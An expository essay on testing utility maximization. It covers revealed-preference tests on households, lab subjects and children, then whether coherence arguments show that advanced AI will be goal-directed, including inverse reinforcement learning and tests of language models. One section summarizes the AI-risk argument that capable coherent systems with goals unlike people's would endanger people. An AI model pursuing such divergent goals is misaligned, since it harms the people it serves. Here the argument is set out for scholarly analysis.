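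Simple rules are common among real subjects. Andreoni and Miller found that 43% of their subjects matched one of three standard utility functions exactly, and each function corresponds to a rule that can be stated in one sentence.

| Rule | What it maximizes | Subjects (of 176) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | One's own payoff | 40 |
| Give both people the same amount | The smaller of the two payoffs | 25 |
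| Give the tokens to whoever gets more for them | The sum of the payoffs | 11 |

An even simpler rule for choosing between pairs is to always take the first-listed option. If the researcher draws every pair from one master list and never changes the order, this rule produces a perfect ranking that matches the list. With ten options and 45 pairs, coin flipping has about a 1 in 10 million chance of producing any perfect ranking. A perfect ranking is therefore very strong evidence against coin flipping, but it is no evidence against the first-option rule.

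The researcher can design the test to catch the first-listed rule. If every pair is shown in both orders, someone following the rule will contradict themselves each time, choosing A over B and then B over A. If the order is random for each pair, they will do no better than a coin flip. But shuffling won't expose someone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, because that rule depends on the names. The researcher would have to change those as well. The envelope rule is harder to deal with, since it satisfies GARP at any prices.

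Rejecting uniform randomness rules out only that one explanation of someone's choices. It does not establish that they are maximizing anything in the ordinary sense of comparing options and taking the best.

### Do these rules maximize something?

An economist could reply that the envelope shopper does maximize a Cobb-Douglas utility function, and so should pass the test. *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2009) describes the general form of this argument, which is that people don't consciously maximize a utility function, but economists can explain their choices as if they did. On this view, how the shopper arrived at the purchases is irrelevant.

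The reply is a correct reading of Afriat's theorem and good enough for many purposes. For example, someone who only wants to predict how many apples the shopper will buy at next month's prices gets the same answer from the envelopes as from the utility function.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when something other than prices and income changes. If the shopper is given a crate of apples, someone who splits the money because of how much they like apples and rolls would buy fewer apples, but someone who follows the envelope rule would still spend half the money on them. With the first-listed rule, it is even easier to show that the choices don't reflect preferences, since reversing the list reverses the supposed preferences. An economist who used that ranking to decide which option would make the chooser better off would just be picking whichever was listed first.

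The as-if reading of a pass is therefore easier to defend because it claims less. It supports predictions in situations like those tested, but not the claim that the chooser would adjust its behavior to keep getting outcomes with high utility. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* argues that the defense has also badly influenced how economists design experiments. To support the stronger claim, an experiment has to change something that would matter to a maximizer but not to someone following the rule, as the crate of apples does.

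## What purchase records and laboratory choices show about people

Records of everyday purchases usually pass GARP, and choices in laboratory experiments often fail it. But random choices pass the usual tests on purchase records almost as often as real households do, while they rarely pass a well-designed laboratory test. The higher pass rate for purchases therefore doesn't by itself show that people are more rational in shops than in experiments.

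### Why yearly purchase records nearly always pass

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchase records for utility maximization without assuming a particular formula for utility. But purchases in yearly data often cannot conflict. Suppose a household has 10 dollars in year 1, when apples cost 50 cents and rolls a dollar, and buys 4 apples and 8 rolls. In year 2 the prices swap, but the household now has 25 dollars. Its new budget line lies entirely outside the old one, so no purchase in year 2 can conflict with the first. Real yearly data are usually even less demanding, because relative prices change far less than this. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, add that purchase records typically lump goods into broad categories, which also weakens the test.

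Klemashev and Shananin (2015), in *Positively-homogeneous Konüs-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting*, tested GARP on randomly chosen groups of goods to see how much it rules out. They wanted a pass to identify goods that belong together, such as close substitutes, but most random groups passed too. Forecasts based on GARP were also vague, and sometimes almost any set of future prices was compatible with the past data.

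One remedy, proposed by Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford in 2003, is to choose the incomes at which to compare purchases. In any one year, many households face the same prices but have different amounts to spend, so researchers can use their purchases to estimate Engel curves, which show how much of each good people buy as total spending rises at fixed prices. In the example, the year 1 bundle would cost 8 dollars at year 2 prices. The household's actual 25-dollar purchase can't contradict the year 1 choice, but the Engel curve estimates what a household with 8 dollars would have bought, and half of the bundles on that budget line would contradict it.

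However, the stronger test applies to an estimated typical household, not to any one family. The estimates also contain sampling error, so a small violation may come from that error rather than from the households' choices. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes a later test by the same team that allows for this by measuring how far the estimated purchases are from the nearest ones that satisfy GARP. The team also used Engel curves to forecast demand, but Klemashev and Shananin give a counterexample to the main theorem behind that method.

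A different remedy is to test a stricter theory. The homothetic axiom of revealed preference (HARP) adds the assumption that at given prices, a household with twice the money buys twice as much of everything. For two purchases it requires

$$(p^1 \cdot x^2)(p^2 \cdot x^1) \geq (p^1 \cdot x^1)(p^2 \cdot x^2).$$

Suppose the household spends its 25 dollars in year 2 on 20 apples and 10 rolls. This satisfies GARP but fails HARP, because the left-hand side is 20 × 8 = 160 and the right-hand side is 10 × 25 = 250. Scaled down to 10 dollars, the year 2 purchase would be 8 apples and 4 rolls, which contradicts the year 1 purchase.

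Income growth therefore can't mask a contradiction in a HARP test, and Klemashev and Shananin found that random groups of goods rarely satisfied HARP unless the groups were large. But a failure is harder to interpret, because people often spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer, which violates HARP without being irrational.

### Spanish households

Beatty and Crawford applied Selten's measure of predictive success to a large, nationally representative panel survey of Spanish consumers covering a broad range of goods. They asked whether a high pass rate was a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". GARP restricted the households' choices very little, and Beatty and Crawford concluded that accounting for this can "radically" change one's view of how well the theory performs.

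Demuynck used data from the same survey to test plain utility maximization alongside three theories of how households plan over time. The sample covered 671 households' spending on 14 categories of nondurable goods over eight consecutive quarters. Every household bought tobacco in every quarter, and in every household the wife was outside the labor market, so the sample was not a cross-section of Spain.

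The table gives the pass rates that follow from Demuynck's three measures of success.

| Theory | Pass rate | Random pass rate | Predictive success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization (GARP) | 92% | 91% | 0.012 | −0.008 to 0.033 |
| Life cycle | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 | −0.002 to 0.004 |
| Tobacco habit | 26% | 23% | 0.033 | 0.000 to 0.066 |
| Fading tobacco habit | 53% | 38% | 0.151 | 0.113 to 0.188 |

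Utility maximization has by far the highest pass rate, but random choices pass almost as often. An error-free optimizer is only 1.1 times as likely to pass as a random consumer, and the interval for predictive success includes zero. If each household were either an error-free maximizer or a uniform random chooser, the estimated share of maximizers would be 13%, with an interval from below zero to 35%, so the data couldn't rule out a share of zero or of a third.

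The life-cycle theory assumes that a household also saves and borrows to get the most utility over time, with each quarter's utility independent of the others. Only one household in the sample passed. The theory has the highest ratio of real to random passes, 6.7, but this is weak evidence because it rests on that one household.

The other two theories let past smoking affect the value of smoking now. In the simpler version, only last quarter's tobacco matters. In the fading-habit version, each quarter's smoking adds to a stock of addiction that wears off gradually. Only about half the households passed the test of the fading-habit version, but random consumers passed much less often, and it was the only theory whose interval clearly excluded zero. Its predictive success was 0.14 higher than that of plain utility maximization, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.18, even though plain utility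 maximization had the higher pass rate.

### Making the budgets cross

Researchers who control prices can make budget lines cross. Harbaugh and colleagues describe an early example from 1973, in which Raymond Battalio and colleagues made large changes to prices at a psychiatric hospital's commissary and recorded what the patients bought. Between 5% and 50% of the patients violated revealed preference, depending on how the researchers treated recording errors. Some patients' tastes may also have changed between price changes, which can look like a violation.

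Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by collecting all the choices in one sitting. Subjects choose a bundle from each of several crossing budgets, and the experimenter then picks one budget at random and gives them the bundle they chose from it. Since any choice might count, subjects have a reason to take each one seriously. Reinhard Sippel gave 42 students ten budgets over eight goods in this way, and 24 of the students violated GARP.

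Animal experiments have used a much weaker test. Rats and pigeons pressed levers for two kinds of food, and the experimenter limited the number of presses and varied how much food each press delivered. When each press delivered less of one food and the animals received enough extra presses to obtain their old diet, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons ate less of that food. Like Becker's random consumer, an animal that pressed the levers at random would almost always do the same, so the results are not evidence against random pressing.

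Harbaugh and colleagues gave schoolchildren and economics undergraduates a harder test. Each page of an 11-page booklet listed three to seven combinations of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and the subjects circled the one they liked best. The researchers compared the results with two kinds of simulated chooser, one that picked uniformly at random from the options on each page and one that drew from the choices real subjects had made on that page.

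| Choosers | Number | No violations | Average number of choices in violation | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7 years old) | 31 | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 42 | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 55 | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random draws from real choices | 10,000 | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |
| Uniform random choice | 10,000 | – | 8.9 | 0.65 |

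About three quarters of the seven-year-olds failed, yet their results are much better evidence of consistent preferences than the Spanish households' 92% pass rate. The children's predictive success is 0.24, about 20 times that of the households, even though their benchmark was slightly harder to beat: it used random draws from real choices, which violated GARP a little less than uniform draws did. An individual child's pass is about 50 times as likely from an error-free optimizer as from such draws.

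Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally. Some of the children who passed might fail a harder test, which might also reveal a difference between 11-year-olds and adults that this one missed. Among the 37 sixth graders with math scores, a score two standard deviations higher was associated with about 25% fewer violations, but this was not statistically significant.

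The study also shows that people can pass by following a rule. The researchers first planned to compare the children with economics faculty and graduate students. Most of these adults took only chips or only juice from each page, and later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they preferred. The researchers replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet studied revealed preference in their course.

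A child could have passed the test by always choosing the first option listed. On every page, that was the option with the most juice. The researchers kept this order fixed so that the children could grasp the options quickly. They shuffled the pages, which made no significant difference, but shuffling would not reveal whether a child was following this rule, because the order within each page stayed the same.

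### Where the 0.90 cutoff came from

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, made it practical to collect many more choices from each person. Each subject made 50 choices by clicking on a point on a budget line on a computer screen. The axes represented two assets, only one of which would pay out. In some sessions each asset had a 1/2 chance of paying, and in others the chances were 1/3 and 2/3.

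With so many chances to violate GARP, hardly anyone satisfies it exactly, so the researchers needed a cutoff for the CCEI. They simulated uniform random choosers, as Bronars had, and Cherchye and colleagues report that most of the simulated records scored below 0.90, which became the cutoff. More than 80% of the real subjects reached it.

The 0.90 cutoff has since become a convention in experiments with quite different budgets, where random choosers may reach it easily. In the altruism experiment, which had only eight budgets, 41% of uniform random choosers had a CCEI of at least 0.95, so at least as many would pass at 0.90. Adding a choice to a record can lower its CCEI but never raise it. A score of 0.90 is therefore harder to reach over 50 budgets than over the first 25 of them.

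Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the method outside the university, on a large panel of people in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices. For each choice, the computer drew a random budget line that met both axes at 100 tokens or fewer and at least one axis at 50 or more.

Silverman (2015) reports CCEI scores for 1,182 people. The mean was 0.88 and the median 0.93. A quarter scored 0.998 or higher, and a tenth scored 0.68 or lower. The median falls between the two most common cutoffs, so at least half of these people pass at 0.90 and at least half fail at 0.95. The share who count as "rational" therefore depends heavily on which cutoff the researcher uses.

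The ranking of people is less sensitive to the cutoff. Choi and colleagues found that, in a Dutch sample, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency went with 15–19% more household wealth. In Dean and Martin's grocery data, differences in consistency between income groups were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for budgets. The Dutch result doesn't have this weakness, because the computer drew everyone's budgets by the same procedure regardless of income. However, this correlation doesn't establish that choosing consistently makes people wealthier.

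### Stricter theories of risk

GARP allows some strange choices between gambles. Suppose two assets, red and blue, are equally likely to pay out. Someone who puts all the money into red every time satisfies GARP perfectly, even when red costs twice as much as blue and buying blue would give the same chance of a prize twice as large. A theory made for risk can rule out choosing red in that case.

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, tested four such theories on the 50-choice data. The most permissive requires only that a chooser prefer one gamble to another whenever it is plainly better, as blue is here. The strictest is expected utility, in which each payoff $x$ has a utility $u(x)$ and the chooser maximizes the average utility

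$$\pi_1 u(x_1) + \pi_2 u(x_2),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities that each asset pays. Rank-dependent utility generalizes this by letting people distort the probabilities according to which payoff is better. Disappointment aversion, with two possible outcomes, is a special case of rank-dependent utility.

A budget line contains infinitely many points, so a computer can't compare the chosen gamble with each of them. Polisson and colleagues proved that checking a small grid is enough. Suppose a subject chooses the payoff pairs (2, 5), (6, 1) and (4, 3) from three budgets. These pairs contain the payoffs 1 to 6, and adding zero gives seven numbers, which form a grid of 49 pairs. The computer looks for seven increasing utility values that make each chosen pair at least as good as every affordable pair on the grid. If such values exist, some utility function explains the choices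 among all the affordable points. To allow for mistakes, the researchers compute an efficiency score for each theory, much like the CCEI.

At an efficiency of 0.9, more than half of the subjects who passed GARP, and over 40% of all subjects, also fitted expected utility. For comparison, Polisson and colleagues tested how often random records that already satisfied GARP, rather than those of ordinary random choosers, would also satisfy the stricter theories. These records effectively never satisfied rank-dependent utility, so they effectively never satisfied its two special cases either. Fitting expected utility is therefore strong evidence that a subject was doing something more specific than choosing consistently in GARP's sense.

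Rank-dependent utility and the theory that only rules out choosing plainly worse gambles had the highest predictive success, because both fit many people whose choices expected utility could not explain, while still rejecting almost as much random behavior. Disappointment aversion is also more flexible than expected utility, but it fit few additional people.

Some simple rules pass even these tests. When the two assets are equally likely to pay, putting everything into the cheaper one maximizes the expected payoff. Someone with logarithmic utility would spend half the money on each. Both rules fit expected utility exactly, and neither requires weighing risks. A person who always buys red passes GARP but violates the stricter theories.

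### One decision or several

A test also requires an assumption about what counts as a single choice. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars to spend in each of two shops on the same day. Apples cost 50 cents and rolls cost a dollar in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. A shopper who spends half the money on each good in each shop goes home with 15 apples and 15 rolls. Buying only apples in the first shop and only rolls in the second would have given 20 of each. The purchases satisfy GARP if each shop visit counts as a separate choice, but the day's shopping as a whole was wasteful.

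Economists call it narrow bracketing when people make each choice separately, and broad bracketing when they consider all the choices together. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 73% of subjects chose a pair of gambles that together gave a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. Another available pair gave a 25% chance of winning 250 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 750. When the researchers presented the combined gambles directly, everyone chose the better one.

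Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, built revealed preference tests for narrow and broad bracketing. They split decisions into parts, each with its own budget, and paid subjects according to the total. The test for narrow bracketing checks whether one set of preferences explains the choices in each part separately. The test for broad bracketing adds up the choices across parts and checks the totals against everything the subject could have obtained overall. The same part appeared in more than one decision, so they could see whether a subject chose differently when the other parts changed.

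In three experiments, subjects divided money between risky assets, divided money between people, or bought fictitious goods whose value the researchers had fixed in advance. Even with a small allowance for mistakes, 40% to 43% of subjects passed the test for narrow bracketing, and 0% to 15% passed the test for broad bracketing.

Those figures are hard to interpret without the random pass rates. Random choices pass some of the study's tests 43% of the time and others only 0.05% of the time. If 43% of real subjects passed a test of each difficulty, predictive success would be zero on the easier test and almost 0.43 on the harder one. For an individual who passes, the ratio favoring an error-free optimizer over a random chooser would be 2.3 on the easier test and 2,000 on the harder one.

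The adjustment matters most for a third theory, partial-narrow bracketing, in which people give some weight to the rest of the decision but not full weight. It includes the other two theories as extreme cases and fewer subjects failed it, so on pass rates alone it looks like the best account. Ellis and Freeman instead gave each subject a Selten score for each theory. Narrow bracketing then best described 73% of subjects, broad bracketing 14% and partial-narrow bracketing just 5%. (The 73% includes people who failed the test for narrow bracketing, so it is a count of best fits and not of passes.)

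Most of these people chose fairly consistently within each part of a decision but not across the whole. Whether they look like maximizers therefore depends partly on whether the researcher tests the parts separately or together.

### The same people in a shop and in an experiment

Experiments have stronger tests, but people may behave differently when they do their own shopping. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two settings in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They used the records of a supermarket chain in southern China to find customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months. They invited some of these customers to an experiment, in which 1,055 participants each made 22 choices between two risky assets.

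People who chose more consistently in the experiment did not tend to choose more consistently in the supermarket. The correlation was close to zero on the CCEI and on each of three other indices. Supermarket choices were also closer to random than experimental choices were.

Weak tests could produce a near-zero correlation between consistency in the supermarket and in the experiment even if consistency were a stable trait. If a shopper's budgets offer few chances for a violation, the score depends mostly on luck and would correlate little with other measures. Some evidence supports this explanation. The same shoppers' scores were only weakly to moderately correlated across types of food or periods, and these correlations rose when the researchers tested stricter theories. But the correlation between the supermarket and the experiment stayed near zero after they adjusted for the power of the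 tests, so weak tests are probably not the whole explanation.

The supermarket prices are another possible source of error. Chen and colleagues calculated each shopper's price for meat by dividing the total shelf price of the shopper's meat by its weight. A shopper who switches from a cheap cut to an expensive one therefore appears to face a higher price for meat, even when no shelf price has changed. The method gives the test more price variation, but some of that variation comes from the choices the test is supposed to evaluate.

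Tests on meat and vegetables alone also assume that a household's other spending doesn't affect how it values those foods. If that assumption is wrong, a household that fails the test may still have coherent preferences over all its spending. Researchers who lack data on the other spending can't simply drop the assumption. Crawford and De Rock cite Varian's result that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one relevant good are missing, one can always fill in values that make the household pass.

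In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between risky assets, divided money between people, and chose between foods. Their consistency scores were moderately correlated across the three tasks, most strongly between the first two. This suggests the experiments measure something that carries over between laboratory tasks. It may be partly skill at such tasks, since practice over the rounds, cognitive ability and the use of simple rules all affected the experimental scores. The supermarket scores varied instead with factors such as season, time of day, discounts and shopping experience.

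Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one, much as psychologists came to distinguish several kinds of intelligence. If so, the link between consistency and wealth in the Dutch study may be real, but it doesn't show that wealthier people are more consistent in the rest of their lives.

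## Whether any behavior can be called goal-directed

According to an influential argument about AI, capable systems will look like maximizers of expected utility, because otherwise they would waste resources. If this is right, we can predict something about advanced AI without testing any particular system. The main objection is that every possible behavior maximizes some utility function, so the prediction doesn't rule out any behavior.

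### The argument from wasted resources

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Given a slice of mushroom pizza, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. The person now has the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because another strategy, keeping the slice, would have done strictly better.

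The same thing can happen with quantities. A trader starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then gives one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. The trader ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a loss of 3 apples. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and the second only if it is worth at most 2, so no single exchange rate fits both.

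Arbital's *Coherence theorems* states the general claim that if no consistent ranking fits an agent's behavior, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky extends the idea to gambles, where an agent that avoids dominated strategies is supposed to behave as if it weighted each outcome's utility by a probability. A machine far more capable than people might still waste something, but people probably couldn't spot the waste, so the machine would look coherent to them.

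In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs how others argue from coherence to a warning about AI. They argue that coherent systems will pursue goals, that very capable systems will pursue them better than people can, and that people will be in danger if the systems' goals differ from their own.

### A utility function for every behavior

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that coherence does not imply goals. Let $h^*$ be the complete history that a system produces, with every observation and action in order, and define

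$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Whatever the system did, it got the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses this whole-history version. Shah's own formula scores single actions, giving 1 to whichever action the system would take after a given history and 0 to any other. A robot that twitches at random maximizes this too, if the function lists the twitches that its random number generator will produce. (If a wrong move could keep the robot running longer, it might gain more points later than it lost. The score therefore has to stay at zero after the first wrong move.)

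People often care about histories, so the construction is less of a trick than it looks. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where they started with less money, much like the pizza eater. As Grace points out, the airline hasn't exploited this traveler, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

A revealed preference test can find a contradiction only by treating some outcomes as the same. The apple shopper failed GARP because the test treated an apple in week 1 and an apple in week 2 as the same good. If they are different goods, the two weeks' choices cannot contradict each other, and the shopper passes.

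The same happens with choices between pairs. If we count "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, no two questions share an option, and any set of answers fits some ranking. For all 45 pairs of ten options, the pass rate for random answers rises from about 1 in 10 million to 100%, so passing is no evidence of maximizing. Adding questions doesn't help, because the theory now has an infinite VC dimension.

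Shah allows that advanced AI may have goals, but argues that the coherence argument needs another premise to show that it will, such as that people will train systems to bring about particular results. That premise may well be true, though it is a claim about how people build AI and does not follow from coherence.

### Inferring a goal from behavior

Machine learning researchers encountered the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out what an agent wants by watching it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns a policy that earns a lot of reward. The inverse task starts from the policy and looks for the reward function.

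Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. An algorithm that always recognized an agent with a constant reward would therefore have to misjudge agents whose reward varies. Their definition of success excludes constant rewards, much as Afriat's theorem excludes constant utility functions.

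Other rewards are harder to dismiss. One robot might earn a point only for reaching a door, while another also earns points for each step toward the door and loses them for each step back. Both may take the same route. More generally, give every state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later. Over a whole journey the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to describe every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies in a task. It also notes that researchers commonly respond to the ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward function fits.

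More observations can remove much of the ambiguity if the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that get a bonus for being unpredictable in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Such an agent takes better actions more often, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. An observer who sees the agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant.

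Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

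One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations do very well by this standard:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
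| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

The second row is Shah's construction again. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and each of these adds only a few lines of code to that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation would need much more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

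Simplicity provably can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, given a reasonable programming language. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation leaves the behavior identical and makes the program hardly any longer. For example, someone who wants to win at chess and usually finds good moves becomes someone who wants to lose and usually picks the wrong moves for losing. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* emphasizes that no future data will separate two explanations that make identical predictions.

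People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. An AI system that infers human preferences would need some of these assumptions too.

### Making the test harder to pass

There are three common ways to rule out Shah's construction. Suppose a robot comes to the same fork ten times, and gets an apple if it turns left and a roll if it turns right. There are 1,024 possible sequences of turns, all equally likely if the robot flips a fair coin each time.

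We can restrict what counts as an outcome. The table shows how many records fit a robot that picks the better outcome at each fork and is never indifferent between outcomes.

| What the utility may depend on | Records that fit | Random pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence of turns | 1,024 | 100% |
| This turn and the number of the visit | 1,024 | 100% |
| This turn and the previous one | 6 | 0.6% |
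| This turn only | 2 | 0.2% |

The strictest version allows only "always left" and "always right". It assumes that the robot doesn't care about anything else, and if that is false, a maximizer can fail. For example, a robot that likes variety and alternates between apples and rolls fails in the last row but passes in the row above.

**Penalize complicated utility functions.** There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits. If each program describes a utility function that fits just one record of $n$ left-or-right choices, then

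$$\text{random pass rate} < \frac{2^{k+1}}{2^n}.$$

With 100 choices and a utility function limited to 80 bits, or about ten characters, random turns pass less than once in 500,000 tries. A utility function that lists every turn of a random record usually needs about 100 bits, which is over the limit.

A simplicity limit assumes a programming language that the theorist hasn't rigged, because a rigged one could give any chosen record of behavior a one-character name. The limit also can't separate goals from habits, because "turn left" is a short rule and "left turns are worth 1" is a short utility function. Simplicity therefore helps to distinguish patterned behavior from random behavior, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of how to interpret the pattern.

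One remedy is to fit a utility function to the robot's old choices and then use it to predict each new choice in advance. A robot that picks randomly between two turns has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten such predictions, however flexible the original theory was. Shah's function, if it is fitted only to the turns so far, makes no prediction about the next turn. This remedy assumes that the robot's preferences stay the same and that the new choices involve the same things as the old ones, and a robot that follows a fixed rule can still pass the test.

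*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applies this approach to language models, partly because philosophers often argue that utility representations "come cheap". The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other statements. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Even the most capable models showed significant incoherence.

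If the seven choice rates came in random order with no ties, they would pass once in 5,040 tries. But a model that always picked the first-listed option would pass every time. The researchers present each pair equally often in both orders, so this model would choose every version half the time, and it would pass because its rates never fall. Ajayi and colleagues also measure whether the rates rise overall, which helps detect such a rule.

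### Does incoherence have to cost anything?

Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent but argues that coherence can still make some behavior more likely. Whether a system is coherent also depends on what it actually prefers, not just on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit its behavior.

Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, and later accepts a 1-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for less access than the original 5-dollar membership gave. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it was built to value the user's money and access to the gym, it has failed by its own standards, and both the program and its designers have a reason to change how it behaves. A less wasteful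 competitor might also replace it.

Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed. A system that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on 12 than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and push more consistently in one direction. Grace presents this as a guess and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. If the guess is right, maximizers are more common than they would otherwise be, but we still can't identify them with a test that everything passes.

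The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must either behave like expected-utility maximizers or risk following dominated strategies. Andrews describes a theorem of this kind about beliefs, Bruno de Finetti's result that a bettor can avoid a guaranteed loss if and only if the bettor's stated probabilities fit the laws of probability. For example, someone who gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance would pay $1.30 for two tickets that together pay $1. But this result doesn't constrain what the bettor wants.

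The best-known theorem about preferences, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't involve losses. One axiom, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example of a gap in preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, and still have none if a dollar came with the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

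Such a person might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. But the person's preferences don't require both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing something worse than an option you previously turned down, which prevents the loss. If the person knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead and has no circular preferences, this policy never requires choosing a less preferred option.

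This affects how to interpret a failed test. If a researcher asks about the same three options in separate questions, the person might pick the album over the egg with the dollar, the egg alone over the album, and the egg with the dollar over the egg alone. These choices form a cyclic triad, even though the person would never lose money by following Thornley's policy. Thornley's argument doesn't affect the pizza example, because the pizza eater strictly prefers each new slice. But it shows that capable systems could avoid obvious waste without a complete ranking.

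### Acting like a maximizer and searching like one

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of an optimizer in 2019. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible actions, plans or other outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, so behaving as if it maximizes something is not enough.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't establish such a search. In one of its examples, a hospital administrator saves as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. The administrator will spend as if a life had a consistent price, perhaps 500,000 dollars. But the administrator may find it taboo to think of such a price, and may instead rearrange the budget until no change would save more lives. This is still a search, but it doesn't use the price an economist would infer from the spending.

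A system could make the same choices as a maximizer without any search. A programmer could record what a maximizer does in each of a million situations and store its choices in a table. A system that looked up its choices in the table would get the same score as the maximizer on any test drawn from those situations.

A system that does well across a huge range of new situations is unlikely to be looking up its actions in a table, because the table would be too large. A table covering every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts would need about $2 \times 10^{90}$ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the system could still be following a compact rule like the envelope shopper's. To tell such a rule from a search, researchers have to look inside the system or run an experiment like the one with the crate of apples.

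Grace gives an example of how a system's internal state can matter. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree on whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that looking inside a system doesn't remove every difficulty. If a mouse runs toward some cheese, its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A researcher who looks for the goal in the mouse's brain must first decide which of these to look for. If every path in the maze leads into a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

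That conclusion seems too strong for narrower questions. A researcher can replace the cheese with another piece, move it, or offer a different food, and each change helps distinguish some candidate goals from others. The answer always depends on the goals and comparison behavior the researcher specified, but other researchers can check it once they know those.

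## Language models choosing from budgets

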